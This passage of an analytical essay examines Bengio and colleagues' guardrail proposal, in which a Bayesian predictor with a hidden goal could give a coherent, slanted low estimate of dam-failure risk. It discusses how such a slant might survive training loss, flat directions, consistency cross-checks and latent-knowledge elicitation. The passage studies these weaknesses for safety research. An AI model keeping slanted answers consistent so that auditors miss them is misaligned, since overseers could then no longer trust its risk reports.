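(The paper gives this formula with m/d and v swapped, which makes the bound too small. With d = 100, m = 2 and v = 0.5, the exact fraction is about 2 × 10^-15, but the printed formula gives about 2 × 10^-28.)

The bound applies only when v is greater than m/d. If v stays fixed while d grows, dangerous predictors become exponentially rarer, which is why Bengio and colleagues expect the enormous number of possible questions to help. But the share of the predictor's total error needed to slant the answer about one dam shrinks as the number of other questions grows.

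The fraction of predictors that make one particular deviation, out of very many possible ones, depends almost entirely on the size of their ordinary errors. To get the dam forecast below the guardrail's 5% limit, a predictor has to lower the honest log-odds by about 1.56. If its ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 1 predictor in 10 million will do this by chance. If the standard deviation is 1.0, about 1 in 17 will. It makes almost no difference whether the predictor can answer a million other questions or a trillion.

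Improving accuracy on questions like this one therefore helps much more than enlarging the space of questions. These figures also assume that errors follow a bell curve, but a predictor with a hidden goal could be very accurate on every other question and still give 0.02 for the dam.

### What training does about the slant

The most direct of three replies available to Bengio and colleagues is that a coherent slant raises the loss on every question it affects. Under the logarithmic score, answering 0.02 for failure has an expected penalty of 0.30. The slant also changes the answers for the probability of an alarm, of failure and an alarm together, of failure given an alarm, and of failure given no alarm. The penalties for all five answers add up to 1.39, more than half of it from the probability of failure given an alarm. Including the related questions in training therefore makes the penalty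 for the lie more than four times as large.

The total is still small when averaged over all of training. With a million equally weighted questions, those five penalties add about 0.0000014 to the average loss. A loss band 0.0001 wide could easily contain both the slanted predictor and an otherwise identical honest one. Raising the average loss by the width of that band would take about 360 affected training questions on this one dam, each penalized about as much as a typical one of the five. Questions that an auditor asks only after training add nothing to the training loss.

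Another reply is that training must give a minimum share of its weight to questions about harm. This could help with one dam if developers included many questions about it in training. But they would need to know beforehand which dam would matter, and have enough evidence for training to push those answers towards the honest posterior.

The remaining reply, that nothing in training rewards understating this risk, concerns C, the effect of training. It gives good reason to doubt that training will push many predictors towards the same convenient error. Without such a push, an accidental error may be as likely to overstate the risk as to understate it. But the objection about one number concerns R, how common the error is before training has any effect. If one predictor in a thousand already has the error in some loss band, R is at least 0.001, and if C is 1, the bound is also at least 0.001.

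Training for consistency may even make the remaining slants harder to catch with cross-checks. LawZero's training penalizes contradictions, and a coherent slant avoids that penalty, though it is still penalized for each inaccurate answer. The training could therefore remove most of the slants that contradict other answers, leaving a larger share of coherent ones among those that remain. There would be fewer slanted predictors, but cross-checks would catch a smaller proportion of them.

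### Flat directions

Training can change some features of a network a lot with little effect on the loss. Researchers call these flat directions. Networks that differ only along a flat direction have nearly equal losses, so a loss band can contain a great many of them.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that flat directions, along which the loss barely changes, could undermine their estimate of how rare dangerous predictors are. Such predictors could be much more common than the simple formula implies if the errors that lead to harm lie along those directions, or even rarer if those errors raise the loss substantially.

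A coherent slant on a rare question is plausibly a flat direction, because it barely changes the average loss and because, among coherent ways of giving the same false answer, Jeffrey's rule changes the predictor's other beliefs least. Real networks may still not vary much in this direction. No single weight sets a network's probability that a particular dam will fail, and changing that probability might require changes that also make its answers about other dams worse.

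### Testing the rarity claim

Researchers could partly settle this by experiment. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors from different random starting points, grouping them into narrow bands of loss, and searching each band for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute the claim that R is small. They also suggest checking whether gradients or other features visible during training predict which members of a band are dangerous. If so, training might favour the dangerous ones by accident.

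Finding no dangerous predictors would be much weaker evidence. If researchers examined 1,000 independent predictors and found no dangerous ones, the true fraction of dangerous predictors could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. No feasible number of training runs could confirm a figure like 10^-20,000. Bengio and colleagues accept that such experiments can refute the claim but not certify it. Certifying it would also require a structural argument or a reliable way to sample predictors from each band.

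Low-loss bands are especially hard to study at the start of training, because almost no random network has a low loss. Bengio and colleagues mention methods from statistical physics for estimating how many states a system has at each energy level, and these methods might be adapted to loss bands. They also propose adding controlled noise to the training updates to explore the bands and perhaps dilute any accidental concentration of dangerous predictors.

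The same experiments could test how well cross-checks work. Researchers could take the predictors that understate one risk and ask each more and more related questions. If the errors are separate, the fraction that passes every consistency check should keep falling as the number of questions grows. If the fraction levels off, the remaining fraction is roughly the share of slants that are coherent. To be useful for auditing, the test would have to include predictors about as capable as the one under suspicion, since less capable ones may not reason consistently enough to keep a slant coherent.

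### Getting at what the predictor knows

An auditor might avoid this counting by finding out what the predictor has concluded. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described in a 2021 report. An AI system may have reached a conclusion internally without stating it, and people can't simply train it to state its conclusions if they have no independent record of them.

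In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio traced the problem to training data that mostly record what people say. A system trained on such data learns to answer as a person would, even when it has inferred a different answer. For the dam, it might infer a 20% risk from sensor readings but report the 2% that a typical engineer would give without those readings.

Consistency checks may not reveal the difference. If the imagined engineer has coherent beliefs, a predictor that answers every question as that engineer would is coherent too. It could give every answer in the slanted column of the earlier table without having a hidden goal or intending to mislead.

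LawZero's design addresses this by separating claims from facts. When the training data record that an operator called the foundation sound, the Explainer must include "the foundation is sound" among the possible explanations, and the predictor must give that statement a probability. An auditor can later ask about the foundation in the same factual form, instead of asking what an operator would say. Bengio and colleagues expect these statements to keep their meaning on subjects with few verified facts, but they treat this as an assumption to test.

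Bengio also proposed asking the predictor about the probability of an uncertain event rather than the event itself. For example, the available evidence may not settle whether a dam will fail, but the statement "the evidence gives the dam less than a 5% chance of failing" is either true or false. Bengio argues that with enough data and computing power, the predictor should not confidently assert false statements of this kind, though it may leave some true ones unconfirmed. A guardrail could then block any plan unless the predictor confidently confirms that the plan's risk is low.

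Asking whether the risk is below 5% helps if the predictor is merely unsure. But a predictor whose answers are slanted and consistent with each other would confidently say yes, in agreement with its earlier answer of 0.02. Bengio and colleagues' accuracy result doesn't rule out such an error for a single dam.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), because a network could encode beliefs that never appear in its explanations. They argue instead that a dangerous system would have to reveal its goals or maintain a coordinated pattern of errors. This defence depends on the claim that such patterns are rare, but a predictor could give a false probability for one dam by changing only one number, which requires no coordination.
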